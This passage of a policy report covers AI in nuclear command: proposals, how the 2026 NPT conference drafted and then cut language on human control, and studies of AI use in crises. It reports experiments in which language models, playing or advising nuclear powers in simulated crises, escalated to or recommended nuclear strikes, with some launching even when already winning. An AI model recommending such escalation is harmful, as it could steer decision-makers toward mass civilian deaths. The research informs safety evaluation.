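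Physical separation would stop a software fault from directly setting off a launch, but it would do little about a false warning, because an officer can pass that on by telephone. The ban on AI targeting would stop software from writing the list of options, but it would also give up the extra care that New Paradigms Forum hopes AI would bring.

Giving up prompt retaliation would help most, because people would have time to find a mistake, whether it came from AI, an older program or a tired officer. It would also be the hardest change to get. A country can wait out an attack and still retaliate only if enough of its weapons survive, and AI-aided tracking threatens their survival. The governments most afraid of losing their submarines or mobile missiles would be the least willing to wait. If the Pentagon is right that China is preparing for launch on warning, China is already moving toward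 faster retaliation.

The reporting proposal builds on Resolution 80/23, which calls only for voluntary information. It would be a large change for the United States and China, both of which Mennesson and Harjani found opaque about AI in nuclear command. Even if countries reported fully, others might not be able to check the reports.

Other proposals address AI use that leaders do not know about. Shanahan wants American officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and wants the armed forces to map how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions. In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin says decision-makers must, at a minimum, know when AI produced an assessment, be able to question its assumptions and confidence level, and have the authority and time to ignore it. Labelling AI-produced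 assessments would be cheap, and a government could start without consulting its rivals. A label would have exposed the error in the missile-brigade example if the second office had also copied it.

Gryazin also suggests using crisis hotlines for incidents involving AI and notifying rivals of exercises with autonomous systems. SIPRI calls for clear red lines on how much AI, and which kinds, governments may put into nuclear and related systems, but does not yet say where those lines should be. *Firebreaks*, the Arms Control Association's joint project with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, may provide a more detailed list.

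Shaw and colleagues share the diagnosis but draw a different lesson. They want the United States to bring more commercial innovation into its nuclear modernisation instead of replacing Cold War equipment with newer versions, and they ask Congress to set up a commission on the subject. Some of their interviewees expected new technology to increase confidence in warnings, so not everyone in this camp wants less AI.

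### Whether AI companies could be a safeguard

Kimball said that the men who run the leading AI companies "cannot be counted on", and cited Oliver Meier of the European Leadership Network. Meier's article for the network, *Want to prevent nuclear war caused by AI?* (2026), is about a speech at the Vatican by Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, responding to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*. Olah said that money, geopolitics and ambition sometimes conflict with doing the right thing, and that people outside the companies must insist on it. Meier saw this as an evasion of responsibility, noted that Olah said nothing about war, and concluded that governments will have to impose the rules.

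This is thin evidence for such a broad conclusion. Olah had seven minutes, and Meier's article contains little about nuclear systems. Meier also acknowledges that Anthropic had refused a Pentagon demand to abandon its principles on human control in warfare, although he says the company still supported the American war against Iran. Olah's remark about incentives supports Meier's case for regulation, because Olah admits that companies cannot always police themselves.

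The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* gives companies a more useful role. They may be the first to notice a dangerous new capability, though weapons experts have to judge what it means. Gryazin similarly argues that developers should allow testing and build systems that people can monitor and halt, while governments bear the main responsibility because they control the arsenals. Giving governments the main responsibility seems right for nuclear command, because a company cannot lengthen a president's decision time or take missiles off alert. It can refuse a contract, but the government can then look for another supplier.

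### The abolitionist objection

Abolitionists think the reformers are still trying to make an unacceptable system safer. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), told delegates in its *NPT News in Review* (2026) that deterrence depends on nuclear risk, and that the only way to eliminate the risk is to eliminate the weapons. On this view, human control is part of the danger because the people in control are threatening to use the weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) attributes the absence of nuclear war since 1945 more to luck than to good management, and lists human error among the ways such a war could start.

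ICAN's *Emerging technologies and nuclear weapon risks* argues that reducing only the risk added by new technology is not an adequate response, because the nuclear risk was already unacceptable. ICAN's director, Parke (2023), wrote that regulating the new dangers "will never be enough". Even a perfect rule on AI would leave the nuclear dangers that existed before AI.

A rule that people must control nuclear weapons could also lend legitimacy to nuclear-armed governments, by implying that those that follow it are responsible owners. In the Review Conference's general debate, Rwanda asked whether states were managing nuclear risks or normalising them, and Nepal objected to the whole idea of "responsible possession", according to a later issue of WILPF's *NPT News in Review* (2026). Neither remark was specifically about AI, but the objection applies particularly well to national pledges, which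 let nuclear-armed states advertise their restraint without giving anything up.

Abolitionists do not usually oppose a rule on human control. Reaching Critical Will asks nuclear-armed states to keep AI out of nuclear command and to maintain meaningful human control, which is stricter than Resolution 80/23. The Non-Aligned Movement and the African Group call for human control "pending" the elimination of the weapons, to avoid legitimizing them. Kimball wants governments to move away from deterrence, so the two camps overlap. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), combines a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command with a demand for elimination on an agreed timetable. It does not define "reckless", but the word suggests that some integration would be acceptable, which Reaching Critical Will would presumably dispute.

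It is still disputed whether partial measures take pressure off governments to disarm. Gryazin replies that risk reduction is "not an alternative to disarmament" but a way to reduce the danger while negotiations are blocked. History gives this some support. The deepest cuts in nuclear arsenals came in the 1990s, under governments that still relied on deterrence, so accepting the weapons for the time being did not prevent large reductions, though it did not lead to abolition either. But even a government that decided tomorrow to disarm would need years to dismantle its warheads, and a false warning could still start a war in the meantime.

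A government can do some of the work alone by conducting a fail-safe review, which examines its own safeguards against unauthorised or mistaken nuclear use. Gryazin recommends that governments repeat the review as they introduce AI. APLN's *Networks Statement on Nuclear Fail Safe* (2026), which the European Leadership Network also published, points out that such measures require no negotiation, treaty or verification. The statement asked the five nuclear-weapon states to consider endorsing them jointly in connection with the Review Conference in April. According to Kimball, the five disagreed at the conference about whether and how to reduce nuclear risks.

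## How the conference's draft text on AI was written and removed

The five nuclear-weapon states could not agree at the Review Conference on how to reduce nuclear risks, but the draft outcome document included a call for human control over nuclear weapons until the day before the conference ended. Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's UN ambassador and the conference president, put the call in the first draft on 6 May 2026, rewrote it twice as delegations commented, and removed it on 21 May.

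### What delegations asked for

A rule that people must keep control of nuclear command systems had wide support at the start. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those that endorsed some version of it. Support thus came both from the Non-Aligned Movement, which wants to abolish nuclear weapons, and from South Korea, which relies on American ones for protection.

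States wanted different rules. Cambodia argued that a government cannot delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. That principle covers only the last step in the command system.

The New Agenda Coalition, a group of six countries that campaigns for disarmament (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa), disputed the neighbouring text on risk reduction. Early drafts presented risk reduction as a step towards eliminating nuclear weapons. When later drafts used the phrase "strategic risk reduction" instead, the coalition called this a "speculative approach" that would let nuclear-weapon states attach new conditions to disarmament. The dispute is relevant to AI because the only surviving reference to new technology is in that part of the document.

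Researchers from Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security planned an event on emerging technologies for 5 May, outside the formal meetings. Their announcement in Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 2* (2026) listed AI alongside missile defence, developments in space and sensors that continuously monitor the whole globe. They warned that the race to develop these technologies could lead to riskier nuclear postures. A rule on human control would not address most of these technologies.

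Some of the early negotiation took place in private. Each of the three Main Committees had a subsidiary body for particular topics, and these bodies did not admit civil society, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 4* (2026).

### How many drafts there were

Accounts of the conference differ on the number of drafts. On the last day, Viet spoke of "four versions", and Sethi and Samudra also count four. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, call the last draft the fifth. The dates support a count of five, because Viet circulated texts on 6, 13, 17, 21 and 22 May. Viet may have counted only the revisions.

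The last text also has two names. It is NPT/CONF.2026/CRP.2/Rev.4 in the United Nations' press release on the closing day, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), and CRP.4 in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) by Hassan Elbahtimy, who followed the talks in New York. Elbahtimy explains that Viet issued it under a new code, which made it seem nearly final. The two descriptions match, down to the deleted paragraphs and the single passage left in brackets, so Rev.4 and CRP.4 are evidently the same document.

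The full wording of the AI paragraph in the first three drafts comes from two unofficial comparisons that an unnamed user posted online. Both are titled *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*. One compares the first draft with Rev.1, and the other compares Rev.1 with Rev.2. The host website labels both as unverified, but their wording matches the phrases that the United Nations, the Arms Control Association and Elbahtimy each quote from the drafts, so it is probably accurate.

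| Draft | Date | On human control | On technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft ("zero draft") | 6 May | "human control over nuclear weapons at all times" | "emerging technologies", without naming AI |
| Rev.1 | 13 May | "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons" | Adds "in particular artificial intelligence" |
| Rev.2 | 17 May | As in Rev.1, with "full and effective maintenance" | Still names AI; adds potential benefits |
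| Rev.3 | 21 May | Nothing | "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| Rev.4 | 22 May | Nothing | As in Rev.3 |

### From the first draft to Rev.2

Viet produced the first draft unusually early. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that delegates at the 2022 conference waited until the final week for a comparable text. Viet's draft had 91 operative paragraphs, and paragraph 61 dealt with human control.

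Under that paragraph, the conference would have called for people to keep control of nuclear weapons until the weapons were gone, for "transparent and evidence-based discussions" among all NPT parties, and for the parties to work towards agreed measures against the risks from emerging technologies. The draft's two examples of those risks were the entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces and interference with communications and command systems. Both are more specific than anything in Guterres's speech. But like his sentence on control, the paragraph did not mention AI.

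The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reports that most delegations thought the draft as a whole was a good basis for agreement but suggested dozens of wording changes. Several wanted stronger language about AI in nuclear command. Rev.1 partly met this request by adding "in particular artificial intelligence" to its mention of the risks from emerging technologies. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* attributes the change to pressure from these delegations.

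In Rev.1, Viet also narrowed the demand for human control from control "over nuclear weapons" to control over "decisions to employ" them, which left out warning and planning.

The new phrase, "human control and involvement", comes from the paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States filed at the previous Review Conference. But that paper also covers the actions that inform and carry out a decision, which Rev.1 left out. So by 13 May the commitment in the draft was weaker than the one that three of the five nuclear-weapon states had already made. Viet also added a clause welcoming the nuclear-weapon states' statements on the subject. These changes look like an attempt to write text that all five could accept.

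In Rev.2, circulated on Sunday 17 May, Viet strengthened "effective maintenance" of human control to "full and effective maintenance" and tied the proposed discussions directly to agreeing on measures. But Rev.2 dropped the two examples of risk and an opening line that noted concern about recent developments. A new phrase gave the discussions a second purpose, to "maximize the potential benefits of emerging technologies to the disarmament and non-proliferation regime".

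That addition partly addressed the Western complaint that Resolution 80/23 neglected AI's benefits. But it covered only benefits to disarmament and non-proliferation, such as better ways to verify that a country has dismantled its warheads. It did not endorse the military benefits that US Strategic Command has in mind.

Even the strongest version of the paragraph was modest. It set no deadline, created no forum for the discussions and assigned no one to check compliance. Resolution 80/23 urges nuclear-weapon states to publish their policies, but the paragraph on AI did not repeat this in any of the three drafts. For a government that had already promised to keep people in charge, the main burden would have been discussing the subject with the other NPT parties.

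### The cut of 21 May

The Main Committees finished their work on Friday 15 May without agreeing on any substantive text, and left the president to resolve the differences. On Monday Viet invited all delegations to comment on Rev.2 paragraph by paragraph in open session. Governments mostly repeated their positions, and two full meetings were not enough to get through the 19 paragraphs of the preamble. Elbahtimy blames the method, because negotiators who can discuss only one paragraph at a time cannot trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another.

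On Tuesday 19 May some governments asked to close the meetings. Viet then excluded civil society and international organisations, and the UN stopped broadcasting the talks. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026) therefore ends its account of the debate on Rev.2 at paragraph 14, apparently still in the preamble. The AI text was operative paragraph 59, and any argument about it during the closed talks was not public.

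Viet circulated Rev.3 early on Thursday. It had 45 operative paragraphs, down from 93 in Rev.2. All language on human control had been removed, as Elbahtimy (2026) reported the same day in *One Day To Go*. Rev.3 replaced it with the phrase about discussing "risks and benefits", which was one item in a longer list of topics for risk reduction.

The new phrase dropped human control, the aim of reaching agreement, and the specific focus on AI. It also dropped Rev.2's limit on the benefits, so a government could now use the discussions to argue that AI makes its nuclear forces more effective.

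Supporters had little chance to restore the text. Viet told a short meeting that morning that "divergences seem to outnumber convergences". He asked delegations to stop improving individual paragraphs and decide whether they could accept the document as a whole, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 8* (2026). A country that insisted on human control at that point risked being blamed if the whole document failed. Viet remained available for private talks, but Rev.4 kept the weaker phrase.

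### Who objected

Sethi and Samudra report that Russia called the reference to human control unnecessary, and that the text was then removed. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf 2026) says that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command. Tariq Rauf's account deserves some weight because he is a former head of verification policy at the IAEA and has long experience of NPT delegations.

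But it is hard to confirm that Russia objected alone. Rauf says the text was deleted in the final draft, although it had already been removed in Rev.3. From 19 May, nobody outside the room could follow the talks, including Reaching Critical Will, which normally records who said what. Another government might have objected quietly, or been glad to let Russia object.

Some accounts spread the responsibility more widely. Flatoff and Kimball write that all five nuclear-weapon states "worked together to methodically eliminate" specific commitments from the text, though they are referring to measures to reduce the number and role of nuclear weapons and do not mention human control. Elbahtimy, who also refers to more than one state, thought the deletion would satisfy "states reluctant to commit to binding constraints on military AI".

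Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip for later negotiations, but they offer little evidence. They name only Russia as an objector, and they do not describe any government offering human control in exchange for something else.

Russia's objection is odd because its own national report gives "human involvement and judgment" a decisive role in the nuclear field, and Rev.2 used the same word, "involvement". Russia may have meant that a collective statement was unnecessary because governments already kept people in charge. But repetition was not normally a reason to leave something out, since the final draft also affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, which the five had all said before.

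The proposed discussions may have bothered Russia more. They would have let all NPT parties ask about AI in nuclear command and work towards common measures, whereas Russia had argued in October 2025 that nuclear-armed states should handle the subject mainly among themselves. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why Viet also cut the sentence on human control instead of cutting only the discussions.

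The other four nuclear-weapon states had little reason to oppose that sentence, since each had already promised at least that people would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither Elbahtimy nor Flatoff and Kimball describe any of the four defending it, and in a body that works by consensus, one determined opponent can be enough to block a text. The promises these governments had made individually or in pairs did not lead them to put much effort into a common one.

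### What else Viet cut

A great deal of other text went at about the same time:

- By Rev.2, Viet had dropped a call for nuclear-weapon states to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Russia and the United States had opposed it.
- In Rev.3, all mention of New START disappeared, including a request that Russia and the United States keep to its limits. So did a paragraph on the safety of civilian nuclear sites in Ukraine.
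- In Rev.4, Viet removed the paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and on the basing of nuclear weapons in allied countries, along with a reference to the IAEA's safety principles for Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

Other passages survived in weaker forms. Early drafts expressed concern about the consequences of "any use" of nuclear weapons, but Rev.4 referred only to "nuclear war". Mexico said in its closing statement that this trivialised nuclear use, since the evidence of humanitarian harm comes from the two bombs dropped on Japan and from nuclear tests. Rev.3 would have required each of the five nuclear-weapon states to answer questions about its national report in open session at every Review Conference. Rev.4 limited this to the next review cycle and to a "private plenary", which probably meant excluding observers. Those sessions could have included questions about AI, since Russia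 and the United States had both written about human control in their reports.

Viet treated AI much like other subjects on which the nuclear-weapon states faced new demands, keeping the general language and removing the specifics. Several of the other deletions spared a government from contradicting its own policy. The United States, for example, does not promise never to use nuclear weapons first, so it had an obvious reason to oppose the paragraph on first use. The AI deletion was different, because no nuclear-weapon state says it wants a machine to decide on a nuclear strike.

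The weakening of the text on risk reduction may have mattered more than the loss of the AI paragraph. In Rev.2, the conference would have called on the five nuclear-weapon states to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war, such as the lowest feasible alert levels and procedures that give leaders more time to decide and catch a mistake. In Rev.3, the five only had to "explore voluntary measures", and the text added that no measure suits everyone.

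Nuclear-weapon states lost some arguments. The United States tried to remove the draft's support for the test-ban treaty, but Flatoff and Kimball report that the majority defeated the attempt. A factual mention of the TPNW also stayed in, although France said it could not accept any reference to that treaty. It is not clear why the many supporters of human control had less success. One possible reason is that the test ban appeared in earlier NPT agreements, including the 2010 Action Plan, while supporters of a rule on AI had no agreed NPT wording to defend.

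### Why the conference failed

Viet circulated Rev.4 around midnight, at the start of the last day. Only paragraph 15 was in brackets, which usually means delegations have not agreed on a passage. The paragraph expressed serious concern about countries that had broken their safeguards agreements and ended with the line "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

The passage on Iran had become steadily less acceptable to Iran. Viet's first draft included the IAEA's finding against Iran, support for a diplomatic solution, and a separate paragraph on the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. The United States opposed the paragraph on the attacks, and Rev.1 left it out. Rev.3 no longer mentioned diplomacy and included the new line about what Iran could never do. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran refused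 to accept that language and objected that the text did not mention the attacks.

When the meeting resumed at about 5 pm, Viet had to decide whether to put a text forward. Doing so would have forced either Iran or the United States, depending on the wording, to reject it in public. He chose not to, and announced that the conference was "not in a position to achieve agreement on its substantive work". He later told reporters that he wanted to remain neutral and that nobody had blocked consensus, because he had seen that there was none. Rauf says China reportedly suggested this approach.

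Iran was the main obstacle but not the only one. Viet said more than one section of the text posed difficulties. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026) reports that many delegations criticised the final draft in their closing remarks. Elbahtimy noticed that even traditional supporters of the NPT had become indifferent to the draft. They had lost too much in the last two revisions to fight for what was left.

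The closing statements were about Iran, Ukraine and broken promises on disarmament. The United States said it had been ready to accept Rev.4 and accused Iran of "holding Treaty members hostage". Its delegate suggested that the Review Conference might now cease to be relevant. According to Rauf, the delegation also said the NPT was a non-proliferation treaty, "not the nuclear disarmament treaty", which is hard to reconcile with Article VI.

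Iran's delegate accused the United States and Israel of attacking a country that had no nuclear weapons activity, and said that 168 students had died in their classrooms on 28 February. He added that the United States, Britain and France were themselves violating the treaty by keeping their arsenals.

Russia regretted that Viet had not put the text forward, called the draft "a serious compromise", and complained that many delegations had come to New York only to settle political scores. China said that arms control does not operate "in a vacuum" and that the NPT remained the cornerstone of the system. The United States proposed saving the section on improving future reviews by adopting it separately. Japan supported this, but Russia and China rejected it, and China argued that delegations could not pick one part out of a package. Viet found no consensus for this proposal either.

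AI did not cause the failure. Viet had removed the disputed language a day earlier, and both Russia, which had objected to it, and the United States described the remaining text as acceptable. If Iran and the United States had settled their argument and everyone else had agreed, the NPT parties would have adopted a document that mentioned neither AI nor human control. For supporters of a rule, failure may have been slightly better than adopting that document. An agreed reference to "risks and benefits" would have become the starting point for the next negotiation, whereas now they can point to Rev.2.

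### Reactions

Viet first called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". The Arms Control Association reported that he told its annual meeting on 2 June that the failure was "disappointing, but it was not surprising", and that common ground "has narrowed but has remained". The New Agenda Coalition blamed the nuclear-weapon states, saying countries without the weapons had shown much more flexibility. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that the treaty's legal obligations still applied.

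Nakamitsu is right about the law, but Elbahtimy considers it too comforting to say that the NPT can manage without agreed outcomes. In Elbahtimy's view, a treaty also depends on its members' willingness to invest in it, and three failures to agree on an outcome suggest that the NPT's members no longer agree on its basic purpose. A rule on human control in an outcome document would depend on the same willingness. The parties will hold their next preparatory meeting in 2028 and Review Conference in 2031.

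*Emerging Technologies and the NPT*, published in October 2026 in the Arms Control Association's magazine, *Arms Control Today*, said the conference had "failed to address the nexus between AI and nuclear weapons" despite the growing debate over AI's dangers. This is a fair description of the result, but it is too harsh if it means that delegates ignored the subject, since they got AI into the text by name and kept language on human control in it through three drafts.

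## Does AI make nuclear use more likely?

Diplomats in New York spent weeks on wording about AI's nuclear risks, but neither their drafts nor Guterres's speech included an estimate of how large those risks are. Nobody can measure them directly because, as far as outsiders know, no government lets AI decide on a launch, and two nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war. Researchers have instead put language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, into simulated crises, and have tested how people respond to advice from software. The false alarms of the Cold War also show what happened when older machines failed. This evidence shows several ways in which AI could contribute to nuclear use, but not that the overall risk has risen. The most quoted figures depend heavily on the rules of the simulations that produced them.

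### Language models in simulated crises

In an early test, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put five language models in charge of invented countries. All five escalated, in some cases to nuclear use, according to a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. The most erratic model was the only one not trained on people's ratings of its answers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025.

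*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. Some models were more aggressive when the researchers asked directly for a team's moves, others when asked to simulate the players' discussion. All of these models are now badly out of date.

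Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the best-known recent test, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026). He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement, and both sides moved at once.

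In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, the kind that destroys cities. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, withdrawing or surrendering. When one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

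All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step that the simulation's random accidents escalated to all-out war. Three of the paper's footnotes contradict the main text by stating that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. Payne set the accident rate at 5 to 15 per cent for nuclear-level actions, so those two wars are little evidence of how often real accidents would happen.

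GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. In games without one, it crossed the nuclear-use threshold 17 per cent of the time and lost every match against the other models. In games with one, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75 per cent of its matches. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have underestimated how dangerous it could be.

However, the rules rewarded escalation. Whichever side took the more forceful action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A threat against cities counted for much less until somebody had used a nuclear weapon. Payne hid the numerical values from the models, but they could see the territory change after each turn. Some of the briefings also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, Payne told the models that the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate".

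The 95 per cent figure may also overstate nuclear use. It covers every action above a certain level, including two that are threats of a strategic attack rather than strikes. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported it as the share of games in which nuclear weapons were used.

A much larger study found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In 76 of the scenarios, the model had to advise a nuclear-armed state in a crisis. It could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers across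 all 151 scenarios.

Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers to the crisis questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up between 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE and 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

The answers were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asked such a model only once would not know whether the answer was typical. Models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because the countries' real policies differ.

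*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found the opposite in a much harsher test. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game against an enemy that could not retaliate. Launching always won, and the instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. Five models launched in at least two-thirds of runs in every version of the game, including versions where they were already winning.

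Touchent also varied the language while keeping the strategic situation the same. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs when prompted in English and in none when prompted in Japanese. When the English prompt included an instruction to reason in English, it launched in 93 per cent of runs, compared with 37 per cent when the instruction was to reason in Japanese.

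GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, which makes it possible to see how much the set-up matters:

| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | A single multiple-choice answer about a crisis | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against a rival | Crossed the nuclear-use threshold in 17% of games |
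| Payne, with a deadline | Up to 12, 15 or 20 turns against a rival | Crossed it in every game |
| Touchent | Last move of a board game, with no possible retaliation | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

These percentages are not quite comparable, because a long game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of such games. That could explain the 17 per cent, but not the results with a deadline. GPT-5.2's tendency to use nuclear weapons evidently varies with the conditions of the game.

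### Why the models escalate

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that the goals set by the game cause the escalation. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, and simulated a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. The models avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let the models write their own moves instead of picking from a list, as in Payne's design, so they cannot say which difference between the two designs mattered.

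Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, blame the texts that models learn from. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about how to accept defeat or end a war. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and models are not trained on the more doubtful private discussions.

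The two explanations are compatible, since an order to win could bring out reasoning that a model learned from books on deterrence. Touchent's results suggest that goals don't fully explain the models' behavior, because some models behaved very differently in English and Japanese even though the goal was the same. Payne explains GPT-5.2's behavior by suggesting that training on people's ratings made it restrained, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this restraint. He could not confirm this without access to OpenAI's training data.

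Panda and Reddie also object to treating these games as evidence about war. They argue that games between models provide data on models, whereas people would still run a real nuclear crisis. Payne largely agrees, writing that "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions." The games are still relevant to how AI could indirectly influence a president, such as by drafting the list of options. The most useful finding here may be how often models suggest nuclear threats. GLM and DeepSeek did so in about a fifth of their answers to Jensen and colleagues, so a planning tool built on either could regularly suggest nuclear threats to a decision-maker. The effect would depend on whether people follow the advice.

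### People who take advice from software

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a security setting. It surveyed 9,000 adults in 2022 across nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's, using the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten or seven seconds to look at each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. They were told the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and it was sometimes wrong.

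Horowitz and Kahn found that, roughly speaking, people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, while those who knew a lot judged it better. This matters for nuclear command because a president may well have used AI without knowing much about how it fails.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The results below are from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide.

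The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the civilians. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Training may explain the gap, but the study cannot establish this because the cadets took the test three years later than the civilians, after chatbots had become common, and had also done better in the practice rounds.

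Kahn and colleagues found that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than over-trust. That figure is probably too high because, judging from the number of trials, it seems to count trials in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

People sometimes reject a machine's correct judgement, with terrible results. Hays cited the USS *Vincennes* as a warning about speed, but Kahn and colleagues point out that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

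Identifying aircraft in a survey is very different from deciding whether a nuclear attack is under way. The cadets were mostly in their early twenties and were earning a few bonus points towards a course. The survey also did not test whether they would miss a danger because the software had not raised an alert. Still, two findings are worrying for missile warning. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been thoroughly tested. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with an erratic one.

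### Three Cold War alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles, and established within minutes that the alarm was false, but fighter aircraft had already taken off. The computers had displayed the data correctly, and the original mistake was in how people had handled the exercise.

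A faulty computer chip caused the alarm of 3 June 1980. Communications equipment at the warning centre constantly sent test messages that should have shown zero missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with other digits, so screens showed changing numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers noticed that the displays at different command centres did not match, and the sensors had again detected nothing. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

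The alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in September 1983 was triggered by sunlight reflected off high clouds, which Soviet satellites misidentified as the heat of missile engines. Petrov had less information than the American officers, because ground radars could not yet have detected missiles coming from the United States. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than the five missiles on his screen, but later said he had been far from certain.

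Better software might have prevented two of these alarms. A program trained on many examples of reflected sunlight might have identified it in 1983, and even a simple program could have detected in 1980 that the displays disagreed. The 1979 alarm would be harder for AI to catch, because planners try to make exercises look like real attacks. Checking the data against independent sensors would work in all three cases, if there was time.

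People caught the mistake each time, but three cases are too few to show how reliably people catch such mistakes. The two countries were also not at war with each other during any of the three alarms. In the middle of a war, an officer might have been much more likely to believe a warning of five missiles.

### Why most alarms would still be false

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000.

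Over ten million days there would be about 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of the 10,099 alarms, or about 1 per cent, would be real. If better software cut the false alarms to 1,000, 99 of the 1,099 alarms would be real. That share, about 9 per cent, is a big improvement, but most alarms would still be false.

Other changes to the same example have larger effects:

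| Situation | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1% |
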